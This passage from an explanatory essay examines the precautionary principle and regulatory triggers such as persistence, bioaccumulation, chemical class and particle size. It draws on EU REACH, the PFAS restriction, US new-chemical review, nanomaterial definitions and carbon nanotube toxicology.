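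The second theorem is harder to avoid. It concerns a more modest rule, which rejects an option only if it is *sufficiently* more likely to lead to catastrophe and the chances involved are not negligible. Most people also believe that a large enough ordinary benefit could sometimes justify that much extra risk. Stewart shows that a single such case is enough to produce a contradiction, because the rule never allows an ordinary benefit to justify that risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) similarly attributes the difficulty to combining precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

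*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) mainly replies that Peterson assumed too much. Regulators often invoke precaution when nobody can compare a catastrophe with ordinary benefits on one scale. Steel objected that any exact figure for the benefit that offsets a given increase in risk would be arbitrary. Stewart's proofs need neither a common scale nor an exact offset, so these replies no longer suffice. A defender can still insist that no benefit ever justifies the extra risk, but few people would follow that rule in practice.

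Stewart develops a better solution from the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi, applying trade-offs and precaution one after the other. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses precaution to choose among those options.

In the earlier product example, releasing now is worth 20 − 150*p* and waiting for a conclusive study is worth 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of harm. Release is better if *p* is below about 7%. If reasonable estimates of *p* run from 1% to 5%, release is best on all of them and precaution does not affect the choice. If they run from 2% to 10%, release is best at the low end and waiting is best at the high end. Precaution then favours waiting, because the worst outcome of waiting is 0 and the worst outcome of release is a loss of 130.

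The first stage normally rules out a far-fetched pathway, since no reasonable estimate makes it likely enough to matter. But this depends on having some evidence to narrow the range of reasonable estimates. If every probability from 0 to 100% counts as reasonable, precaution always requires the company to wait, however far-fetched the worry is.

### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a more practical objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people mostly discover dangers by trying things and correcting their mistakes. If they must prove something safe before trying it, they will never learn whether it is, and they will also lose the wealth and experience that help them cope with surprises.

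The argument is strongest when no part of the pathway is known. Nobody can design a test for an effect that nobody has imagined, so ordinary use may be the only way to find it. If so, a ban prolongs the ignorance that justified it. Adam Thierer extended this reasoning to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He proposed that governments allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

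Some trials do reveal a danger early. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, describes the first human trial of TGN1412, an anti-inflammatory drug, at a London hospital in 2006. Six healthy volunteers began vomiting soon after they received the drug, and all six ended up in intensive care. Doctors recognised the danger almost at once, before thousands of patients had taken the drug.

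In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an argument against nuclear power, the political philosopher Robert Goodin wrote that such learning is possible only if there is good reason to expect that any errors will be small, and if people can recognise and correct them in time. The drug trial met both conditions, but CFCs met neither, because people had used them for decades before anyone suspected a problem, and the gases already in the air could not be removed.

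Asbestos shows that trial and error can fail simply because the harm appears late. The European Environment Agency begins its account with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring people and that its particles were sharp and jagged. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. By then about 3,000 people a year were dying from asbestos in the United Kingdom, and researchers expected another 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. Asbestos disease takes decades to appear, so the people expected to fall ill had already inhaled the dust.

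However, Deane had evidence of injuries, so the asbestos disaster is a stronger reason to act on early warnings than to act without any. The better argument for acting without a warning is that trial and error breaks down for things that persist, spread and cause harm late. Two of these properties can be measured in advance, and a trigger based on them would apply mainly where trial and error, Wildavsky's method, is least reliable. People would remain free to experiment with most other things.

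### How often has precaution been a mistake?

Both sides appeal to history. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 case studies, all of "false negatives", meaning hazards that governments treated as harmless until the damage became clear. The Agency chose them from well-known hazards that were understood well enough to judge the official response. Many contributors had taken part in the events, including Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole and wrote the chapter on the ozone layer.

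The European Environment Agency also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution. They pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples, but after a closer look they declined to put forward even the best half dozen. A second volume followed in 2013, and the Agency counted only five examples of precautionary action among 34 case studies.

These histories are good evidence that delay can be disastrous. We cannot use them to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be right, because starting from known disasters leaves out warnings that were not followed by harm.

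For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They found 88, mostly in a handful of works by critics. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if an authority had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence, they relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national ones, and otherwise on journal articles.

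The full list in Hansen and Tickner divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
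| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

From 1977, the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Scientists now think the mechanism that caused those tumours is irrelevant to humans. US regulators also held back food irradiation despite good evidence that it was safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted to make up for a blight that proved much milder than expected.

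The fourth case, swine flu, is the most instructive because the precaution had its own unforeseen pathway to harm, much as Sunstein would predict. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The syndrome affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

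Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disagrees in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), arguing that the study's criteria made false positives hard to find. He says the study labelled some very uncertain risks "real" because it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. A commentary from the Cambridge Network, a British business association, also complains that most of the alleged false positives disappeared only "by their definition", and calls the European Environment Agency's second volume "highly political".

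The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem for the study's conclusion than any mislabelled ones. Regulation of a harmless product will tend to stay in the undecided group for a long time, because it is very hard to establish that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If half of the 32 risks don't exist, there could be as many as 20 false positives instead of 4. A real risk also doesn't prove that a rule was worthwhile. The study correctly counts DDT as a real risk, but this doesn't settle whether restricting it killed more people through malaria than it saved.

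Costs are also difficult to count. Hansen and Tickner credit the mistaken measures with useful side effects, such as better disease surveillance and new research into Guillain-Barré syndrome. They acknowledge that a full accounting would include the costs and benefits of the alternatives. No complete estimate exists for food irradiation, but a partial one from the US Department of Agriculture put the benefits at more than twice the costs. Patients with asbestos cancers can often identify the factory responsible, but people who caught food poisoning in the meantime had no way of knowing that irradiation might have prevented it.

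Even a perfect count would not give an error rate for property-based triggers, because the 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of precautionary rules. Most of them also began when somebody suspected a particular harm.

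## How do chemical laws act when toxicity is unknown?

Since 2007, REACH, the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals, has allowed the EU to restrict some chemicals that nobody suspects of any particular harm. Companies must register any substance they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year, and from ten tonnes they must also assess its safety. According to *Part C*, guidance from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which administers the law, each safety assessment must cover how long the substance lasts and how much it builds up in living things. Substances that exceed certain limits on both count as "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" (vPvB), whether or not they are toxic.

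### The limits in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of REACH measures persistence by half-life. It measures bioaccumulation by the bioconcentration factor, which is the concentration of a substance in fish divided by its concentration in the water around them. There are separate limits for substances that are known to be toxic:

| | Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) | Very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) |
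|---|---|---|
| Half-life in seawater | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Evidence of toxicity | Required | Not required |

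A substance has to exceed only one of the half-life limits in its column.

Suppose two substances have passed every toxicity test run on them. Both build up in fish to 6,000 times their concentration in the water, so fish in water containing one microgram per litre would end up with about six milligrams per kilogram. Both break down quickly in soil and sediment. In river water, one has a half-life of 70 days and the other 59 days.

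The 70-day substance exceeds both vPvB limits, so the EU can list it. The 59-day substance builds up enough in fish to meet one vPvB limit but falls just short of the other, for persistence. It meets the lower PBT limits, but those apply only to toxic substances, so the EU can't list it on that basis either. If a later study showed that it was toxic, the EU could list it.

These two substances would behave similarly in the environment. At the same rate of emission, the first would build up to a level only 19% higher than the second. A year after emissions stopped, 2.7% of the first would remain and 1.4% of the second. A laboratory might struggle to tell them apart. The standard test in natural water normally runs for no more than 60 days, so the 70-day figure would be an extrapolation. Temperature also affects the result, since many substances break down about twice as fast at 20°C as at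 12°C.

Assessors do have some discretion. Under the legal text in ReachOnline's *Annex XIII*, they use expert judgement to weigh all the relevant evidence together, including monitoring data, computer predictions and results for similar substances. They also consider what a substance breaks down into, so they could still list the 59-day substance if it broke down into something longer-lived. The criteria cover only organic substances, including those that contain metals, so the objection that sand and water are also persistent does not apply.

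Relying on fish to measure accumulation is a weakness. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, pointed out that some substances build up in mammals through the food chain without concentrating in fish. PFOA is one of them, because fish can shed it through their gills, while it stays in people's blood for years. A 2011 revision allowed assessors to use evidence from mammals, and in 2013 the EU listed PFOA as a PBT substance partly on that basis.

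### Why the EU does not ask for evidence of toxicity

Assessors normally judge a chemical by comparing predicted exposure with the highest dose that seems safe. Annex I of REACH, reproduced in ReachOnline's *4.0.: Introduction*, rules out this comparison for PBT and vPvB substances because nobody can assess their long-term effects or exposure "with sufficient reliability". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) applies the same reasoning to veterinary medicines and concludes that no one can reliably set a safe environmental concentration for such a substance.

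When the European Commission (2011) revised Annex XIII, it gave another reason, which was that international experience shows these substances are a very high concern. This repeats the argument from the historical record and has the same weakness. The reason in Annex I is better for a substance with no record because it shows that a finding of safety would be unreliable, although it does not show that the substance is likely to do harm.

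### What happens to a listed substance

ECHA first adds the substance to a list of "substances of very high concern". Listing does not ban the substance, but anyone who supplies a product containing more than 0.1% of it must tell business customers that it is present, and tell consumers who ask.

The European Commission can later move the substance to a second list, Annex XIV. This sets a "sunset date" after which companies must stop using the substance unless the Commission authorises them to continue (Rauert, 2014, *Proposal for a harmonised PBT identification across different regulatory frameworks*). For many other dangerous substances, a company can get authorisation by showing that it controls the risk adequately. It cannot do this for a vPvB substance, because no one can say what level of exposure is safe. Instead, it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that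 no suitable alternative exists. Under the stricter rules for biocides (products that kill pests and germs), regulators generally refuse any product that contains a PBT or vPvB substance.

Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance in detergents, went through the whole procedure. ECHA listed it in 2008 as very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), and its sunset date was in August 2014. Regulators already suspected that it might cause cancer, but the listing did not depend on that suspicion.

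### Chemicals that travel in water

A persistent chemical that dissolves well in water may build up too little in fish to meet the vPvB criteria. It can still pass through soil into groundwater and reach tap water, and it is hard to filter out. In 2023 the EU therefore added hazard classes to its chemical labelling law. One covers "very persistent and very mobile" (vPvM) substances and, like the vPvB class, requires no evidence of toxicity. Another covers substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT).

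The half-life limits are the same as in Annex XIII. Mobility depends on how strongly the substance sticks to organic matter in soil, which chemists express as a ratio called K<sub>OC</sub>. A substance is mobile if this ratio is below 1,000 and very mobile if it is below 100. Regulators could have set the limit for mobility higher. Umweltbundesamt's *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation*, an earlier German proposal, counted any substance with a ratio below 10,000 as mobile.

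The immediate duty on a company that sells a vPvM substance is light. The company must warn on the label that the substance can cause very long-lasting and diffuse contamination of water resources. This has applied to newly marketed substances since May 2025 and to older ones since November 2026.

### New chemicals in the United States

American law relies less on fixed criteria and more on the judgement of officials. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical. It must submit any safety data it already has, but it does not have to generate new data. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data.

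When a new chemical's toxicity is unknown, EPA scientists find tested chemicals with similar structures and assume that the new one will behave like them. They estimate persistence and bioaccumulation the same way. In 1999 EPA announced that it would normally require controls on a new chemical with a half-life over two months and a bioconcentration factor of at least 1,000. If the half-life was over six months and the factor at least 5,000, EPA would normally ban the chemical until the company had tested it. The 70-day substance would face controls under this policy, and the 59-day substance would narrowly miss them again.

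Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA did nothing within the 90-day review period. Congress then required EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical. If officials find that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production. If they have too little information for a reasoned evaluation, they must issue an order that restricts or forbids production as far as necessary to protect people and the environment.

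The main limit on this power is that it applies only to new chemicals. When the system began, EPA accepted about 62,000 existing chemicals without review, so an old coating could stay on sale while officials held up a new one that broke down faster.

Regulators can act on a chemical's similarity to another before they know how toxic it is, as EPA did with GenX. In 2008 DuPont notified EPA that it planned to use GenX in place of PFOA to make non-stick plastics. EPA knew little about GenX but noticed that it resembled PFOA. In January 2009 it allowed production on condition that DuPont ran toxicity tests and captured 99% of emissions and discharges. This was a sensible precaution, and EPA later concluded that very small doses of GenX can damage the liver.

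In 2017, however, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. It came from a DuPont plant upstream, where another process had been producing it as a by-product since about 1980. EPA had judged the chemical correctly, but its order exempted by-products, and these caused most of the damage.

### PFAS, one compound at a time

GenX and PFOA are both PFAS, and the raincoat coating would probably be one too, because PFAS repel water and grease. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s, and for most of that time regulators dealt with them individually, if at all.

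Regulators began with PFOS, which manufacturers used in stain repellents and firefighting foam. In 2000 its main producer, 3M, announced that it would stop making the compound, having found it in the blood of people across the United States. The EU restricted PFOS in 2006, and the countries in the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty on persistent organic pollutants, did so in 2009. PFOA followed, with an EU restriction in 2017 and a treaty ban in 2019. By then there was strong evidence that PFOA was harmful, including a study of about 69,000 people who had drunk water polluted by a DuPont plant. Researchers could do this study only because the pollution had already happened and a lawsuit funded the research.

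DuPont replaced PFOA with a close relative, GenX, and 3M replaced PFOS, which has eight carbon atoms, with a four-carbon version. The EU listed both replacements as substances of very high concern, GenX in 2019 and the four-carbon compound in 2020. Regulators call this pattern "regrettable substitution". Banning a compound because of evidence against it predictably leads to this pattern, since the easiest replacement is often a similar molecule that nobody has studied.

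In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors counted about 1,400 PFAS in production and use, and found that the EU takes an average of five years to restrict one. Even if officials worked on 20 at a time, they would need 350 years to restrict them all. The EU's REACH regulation rests on the principle "no data, no market", but the auditors found that this has remained largely theoretical for PFAS, and that the EU lacks the data to assess the hazards of most of them.

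Some recent rules cover groups of related compounds. In 2026, the EU classed a family of acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms as persistent organic pollutants (Générations Futures, *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants*, 2026). A manufacturer can no longer avoid the rule by adding a carbon atom to a ten-carbon chain, but it can still switch to a shorter chain or a different family.

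### The proposal to restrict the whole class

In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed to restrict all PFAS at once. Their definition covers nearly any substance with at least one carbon atom bonded to two or three fluorine atoms and to no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. The law firm CMS says in its summary, *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, that this definition covers about 14,000 chemicals, while the auditors put the number of existing PFAS at around 10,000.

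The trigger is a chemical structure, used as a proxy for persistence. Anyone who knows a molecule's formula can apply this test without measuring a half-life. The proxy is good because these compounds either last a very long time or break down into other PFAS that do. The five countries excluded a few subgroups that degrade completely.

The group approach is meant to prevent regrettable substitution, as ChemLinked's *ECHA Risk Assessment Committee Adopts Opinion on Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026) notes. It should also make enforcement easier, because an inspector who finds a lot of fluorine in a jacket can ask the manufacturer to explain it instead of testing separately for each of thousands of compounds. This could matter a good deal, because the auditors found that a third of EU countries carried out no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

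Many toxicologists object that PFAS are too varied to treat as one class. They include gases, liquids and solid plastics, and some leave the body within days while others stay for years. In *Grouping of PFAS for human health risk assessment* (Anderson et al., 2022), most of a panel of experts thought that regulators should not group all PFAS when assessing health risks, and that persistence alone was not a sufficient reason to do so.

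The panel was probably right about assessing risks to health. Officials setting a safe dose for drinking water can learn little about a refrigerant gas from data on PFOA. But the proposal is meant to stop substances from accumulating when nobody can remove them later, and for that purpose the relevant similarity is that they all persist. This defence works only if persistence is a good enough reason to act, so grouping does not avoid the earlier dispute.

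Industry's best objection to the restriction is that fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans, cable insulation and medical implants, have molecules that are mostly too large to enter cells. Scheringer and Cousins left polymers out of their argument that nearly all organic chemicals are toxic at some dose, so the general case for regulating chemicals because they persist does not easily extend to fluoropolymers. Supporters of the restriction answer that factories release smaller PFAS when they make these plastics, as DuPont did with PFOA, and that incinerators may release more when they burn them. These releases are a good reason to control factories and incinerators, but a weaker reason to ban the plastics in products such as heart valves.

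The five countries originally proposed ending most uses after 18 months and giving uses without a ready alternative another 5 or 12 years. Active ingredients in medicines and pesticides would be exempt with no time limit, because other laws cover them. In 2025, after receiving more than 5,600 comments, the countries revised the plan, assessed eight more sectors and considered letting some industries continue under strict emission controls.

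Two ECHA committees then examined the proposal, and *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026) summarises their conclusions. In March 2026 the risk committee confirmed that PFAS are hazardous, citing persistence, bioaccumulation, mobility and certain health effects, and found that existing rules do not control emissions well enough. It wanted exempt users to label their products, report to the authorities and write plans for managing PFAS at each site. The socio-economic committee, in its draft opinion, supported a ban with exemptions for particular uses but could not tell whether these extra duties were proportionate. Neither committee had evaluated the eight added sectors in detail, so the socio-economic committee recommended temporarily exempting all of them, including military equipment, printing and seals for machinery.

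María Ottati, who chairs the socio-economic committee, defended the exemptions, saying they would let uses continue where an immediate ban would do more harm than good. AIHA (2026), an American association of workplace health specialists, quotes her statement. The committee received 3,511 comments on its draft, over a thousand of them from Germany and about 600 from Japan.

It adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, again supporting a ban with justified exceptions, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The proposed ban is not yet law, as ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) explains. ECHA is due to send both opinions to the European Commission by the end of the year. The Commission will then draft the restriction, and EU countries will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports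 that the legislation is planned for early 2027.

The scientific evaluation alone took almost five and a half years from the first formal notice, which is slow but not much slower than the average for a single PFAS. A less obvious drawback was that, according to the auditors, nobody had started a new EU restriction on any other PFAS since the proposal for the whole class.

The savings from a restriction are hard to estimate. *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*, in The Brussels Times, describes a European Commission study that estimated PFAS pollution could cost Europe about €440 billion by 2050 if it continues at current levels. The study counted health costs for only a few PFAS. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from ‘forever chemicals’*, cites an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for health care alone, and even the lower figure would add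 up to over €1.2 trillion by 2050. If economists differ this much about some of the best-studied persistent chemicals, they are unlikely to produce a useful estimate for one with no known effects.

### Hazard or risk?

The PFAS proposal is part of a long dispute about the basis of chemical regulation. Under a hazard-based approach, officials restrict a substance because of its properties. Under a risk-based approach, they also estimate how much of it people or wildlife will encounter, and restrict it only if that amount is likely to do damage. (The vPvB criteria usually count as hazard-based, although persistence and bioaccumulation do not by themselves show that a substance can cause harm.)

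The argument for the risk-based approach is that exposure can differ enormously between uses. Fluorinated ski wax comes off in the snow, while a chip factory may use a fluorinated gas in sealed equipment and destroy most of what is left. Even if the two substances were equally persistent, banning the wax would prevent far more pollution per euro than banning the gas. In *Risk versus Hazard* (2011), the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt criticises European regulators for moving inconsistently between hazard-based and risk-based regulation, and favours a greater role for risk assessment.

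Defenders of the hazard-based approach reply that regulators are bad at predicting exposure. EPA's order on GenX assumed that the substance would come from the process DuPont had described. Risk assessment can also take so long that it protects nobody. Asbestos was well known to be dangerous, yet EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses, which it issued in 1989. A court struck down most of the ban two years later, partly because EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. EPA did not ban the remaining uses of white asbestos until 2024.

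If officials can act only on evidence of toxicity, a company has little reason to look for any, and its untested product has an advantage over a competitor's well-studied one. A rule triggered by a chemical's persistence in the environment removes some of that advantage. It also gives chemists a definite goal, which is to design molecules that break down after use.

In practice, European regulators combine the two approaches. REACH allows a broad restriction like the one on PFAS only if there is an "unacceptable risk", which seems to require an estimate of harm. For very persistent substances, ECHA treats emissions as a proxy for risk, on the grounds that every kilogram released adds to a stock that nobody can remove. Officials then compare the cost of each restriction with the emissions it would prevent. They can therefore treat the ski wax and the chip factory differently, although one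 rule covers both on the basis of a shared property. But the chip maker has to argue for an exemption, whereas in a purely risk-based system the regulator would have to argue for a ban.

### The cost of testing everything

Governments could address ignorance about toxicity by requiring companies to test every chemical before they sell it. In *Chemical regulators have overreached* (2009), Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that meeting REACH's testing requirements would cost €9.5 billion and use 54 million laboratory animals over ten years. ECHA disputed this and estimated €1.3 billion and 9 million animals. Much of the difference came from how many substances each expected companies to register.

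Tests for effects on fertility and offspring are the most expensive. The traditional version follows two generations of rats and uses about 3,200 animals for each chemical, so testing the 1,400 PFAS now in use would take around 4.5 million animals. Those tests would cover only one type of harm and would examine each substance separately, although people are exposed to mixtures.

Persistence is much cheaper to check. In the usual screening test, a laboratory adds the chemical to water containing microbes, often from a sewage works, and waits 28 days. If the microbes break down most of it, the company can normally treat it as not persistent without further testing. If they don't, the company can pay for a longer test to measure the half-life, or assume the chemical is persistent and control its emissions. Neither test uses animals. The maker of the raincoat coating might need only the 28-day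 test to show that the persistence rules do not apply.

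## Was size a good trigger for nanomaterials?

Most chemical laws identify a substance by its composition, so a company that grinds an old pigment a thousand times finer still has the same substance and may have nothing new to declare. In the early 2000s this began to look like a gap in the law. Manufacturers were producing more and more materials with particles less than 100 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Scientists had reasons to think such particles might behave differently in the body, though nobody had shown that these products had made anyone ill.

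### Why small particles raised concern

The simplest reason size matters is surface area. A cube one centimetre wide has a surface of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide, the same material has a surface of 600 square metres, more than the area of two tennis courts. A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, so a fine powder can react much faster than a coarse one. Some materials also become reactive in new ways. Gold is normally inert, but gold particles a few nanometres wide can speed up chemical reactions.

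Some evidence also came from animals. In the early 1990s, toxicologists at the University of Rochester gave rats titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in particles about 20 or 250 nanometres wide. The smaller particles inflamed the lungs more than an equal mass of the larger ones. Very small particles can also enter cells, and some can pass from the lungs into the blood.

All this suggested that the results of a safety test on the coarse form of a material might not hold for the fine form, which is a reason to test the material again. Small size alone is hardly a reason to restrict it, however. The argument is weaker than the one for regulating persistent chemicals, because small size does not imply that any harm would be widespread or hard to reverse. A nanoparticle may dissolve within minutes or clump with others into something much larger.

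### From a moratorium to a definition

By early 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada, was calling for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. That year the British science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), saw no case for a moratorium. It recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that nobody release free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

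Campaigners at Corporate Watch (2004) thought the academies' position vindicated the early critics. It partly did, since the academies accepted that small size could matter before anyone had proved an injury, but not that it justified stopping production.

Officials had to define nanomaterials before they could treat them as new. In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. It admitted there was "no unequivocal scientific basis" for any particular percentage. Its scientific advisers had suggested 0.15%, but the Commission thought this threshold would cover too many materials.

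Defining nanomaterials by particle number has odd effects. A powder with equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres wide counts as a nanomaterial, although the small particles make up only a thousandth of its mass. If the small particles fall to 49% of the total number, the powder no longer counts. A powder whose particles are all 101 nanometres wide doesn't count either. RIVM, a Dutch public health institute, called the size limit pragmatic in *Regulation of nanomaterials needs more than definition alone* and said it lacked a solid scientific basis.

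Measurement is also expensive. According to Chemistry World's *Report concludes that companies will need lots of methods to define nanomaterials*, electron microscopy gives the clearest results but costs the most, and the cheaper methods give less meaningful results. Makers of titanium dioxide and other powders feared that products they had sold for decades would suddenly be classified as nanomaterials.

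The *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (European Commission, 2022) kept the 50% threshold and the size range of 1 to 100 nanometres, after a review begun in 2013 had considered raising or lowering the threshold. It limited the definition to solid particles and dropped an option to use a lower percentage where there were concerns about health or the environment. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety, objected that the new definition was too restrictive and could weaken public protection.

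### What the definition requires companies to do

A recommendation imposes no duties by itself. These come from separate laws, some of which have definitions of their own:

- **Chemicals.** Since 2020, companies registering a substance under REACH have had to describe any nanoforms of it, including their size, shape and surface treatment, and to show that the safety data apply to those forms. In June 2025 REACH still used the definition from 2011, as the Joint Research Centre's *Two certified reference materials more reliable nanomaterial testing* (2025) notes.
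- **Cosmetics.** The law of 2009 told companies to notify the European Commission six months before selling most products with nanomaterials in them, and to put "[nano]" after the ingredient's name on the label. It covered only materials that someone had made on purpose and that were insoluble or persisted in the body.
- **Food.** Producers need approval before they sell food containing engineered nanomaterials, and must label them. If a manufacturer changes the particle size of an approved additive significantly, the new version may need its own approval.

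Most of these duties require companies to supply information, which is a sensible use of a trigger as crude as size. They can also lead to restrictions. In 2024 the EU banned nanoparticles of gold, platinum and copper, among others, from cosmetics after its scientific advisers raised concerns about them and companies did not supply enough data to resolve those concerns.

### Should there be a definition at all?

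Three months before the European Commission adopted its first definition of nanomaterials, Andrew Maynard, then director of the University of Michigan's Risk Science Center, argued in *Nature* that regulators should not adopt one. Hermann Stamm, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, replied in August 2011.

Maynard had once strongly supported a regulatory definition, but in Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011) he explained that research had changed his mind. Size affects how particles cause harm across the whole range from tens of micrometres, where they become small enough to enter the body, down to a few nanometres. Different mechanisms matter at different sizes, and scientists had found no general rule that applied only below 100 nanometres. He worried that a definition chosen for political convenience would not show producers or consumers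 whether a material was dangerous.

NANOTEC's *Don’t Define Nanomaterials* summarises his alternative as a list of nine or ten attributes, such as size, shape, porosity, surface area and chemistry. A panel of experts would set the value of each attribute at which regulators should act, and change these values as evidence grew.

Stamm conceded that nanomaterials vary widely, but thought a definition was urgently needed to identify materials that deserve attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous". According to NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*, he argued in a letter that size is the best basis for a broad definition, because all nanomaterials have structures on the same tiny scale and these structures modify their other properties. Such a definition would help with labelling and show regulators where a safety assessment might be necessary.

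Maynard and Stamm disagreed mainly about what evidence a trigger needs. Maynard wanted evidence that a given value of an attribute changes how a material behaves in the body. The 100-nanometre limit would meet that standard only with evidence that materials in general start to behave differently around that size. Stamm needed only a measurement of the particles to put a material in the class, and expected the evidence of harm to come from the assessments that followed. Both accepted that new findings should change the rule, Maynard by moving trigger points one at a time and Stamm by revising the definition.

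Stamm had the better case for a duty to disclose or test, since it makes little sense to require evidence of harm before imposing a duty meant to produce that evidence. Maynard's objection is much stronger against a ban or a warning label. But his list of attributes is hard to use when the path to harm is unknown, because experts can set a trigger point for an attribute such as porosity only if they have some idea of how it leads to injury. In 2011 they had little evidence of this for most attributes. Long, thin fibres were an exception, because toxicologists had decades of evidence from asbestos.

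### The pathway for carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon, usually far longer than they are wide, and their resemblance to asbestos fibres worried toxicologists. In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested whether nanotubes affect mice as asbestos does. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that lines the chest and abdomen. The researchers injected 50 micrograms of fibres into each mouse's abdomen, where the lining is easier to reach than in the chest, and looked for inflammation one and seven days later.

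Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, give the dimensions of the four nanotube samples:

| Nanotubes | Average thickness | Length | Inflammation and scar-like lumps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15 nm | 1–5 micrometres | No |
| Tangled | 10 nm | 5–20 micrometres | No |
| Long, from a company | 85 nm | 40–50 micrometres, with 24% over 15 | Yes |
| Long, from a university | 165 nm | 20–100 micrometres, with 84% over 15 | Yes |

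Other mice received long or short fibres of brown asbestos, or carbon black, a soot-like powder of compact particles. The long asbestos caused inflammation and lumps (granulomas), but the short asbestos did not.

The European definition would have sorted these samples badly. It would have covered both harmless samples, which were also the thinnest. Judging by average thickness, it would have missed the university's sample, which had by far the largest share of long fibres.

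*Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) sets out a pathway that could explain the result. Some inhaled particles reach the narrow space around the lungs. Short particles drain out through pores in the chest lining, but long fibres get stuck there. Immune cells called macrophages then try to swallow the fibres. If a fibre is too long for the cell to enclose, the attempt fails and causes inflammation, which over many years may lead to cancer. The chemical composition of a fibre matters mainly because it affects how long the fibre lasts in the body.

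Stiffness matters because a long tube that curls into a ball behaves like a compact particle, and a macrophage can swallow it. Very thin tubes bend easily, so being smaller can make a nanotube safer. Durability matters because a fibre that breaks into short pieces can drain away. *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* reports tests of several types of nanotube in simulated lung fluid. After ten weeks, one long type had lost many of its longest fibres, and it then caused very little inflammation in mice.

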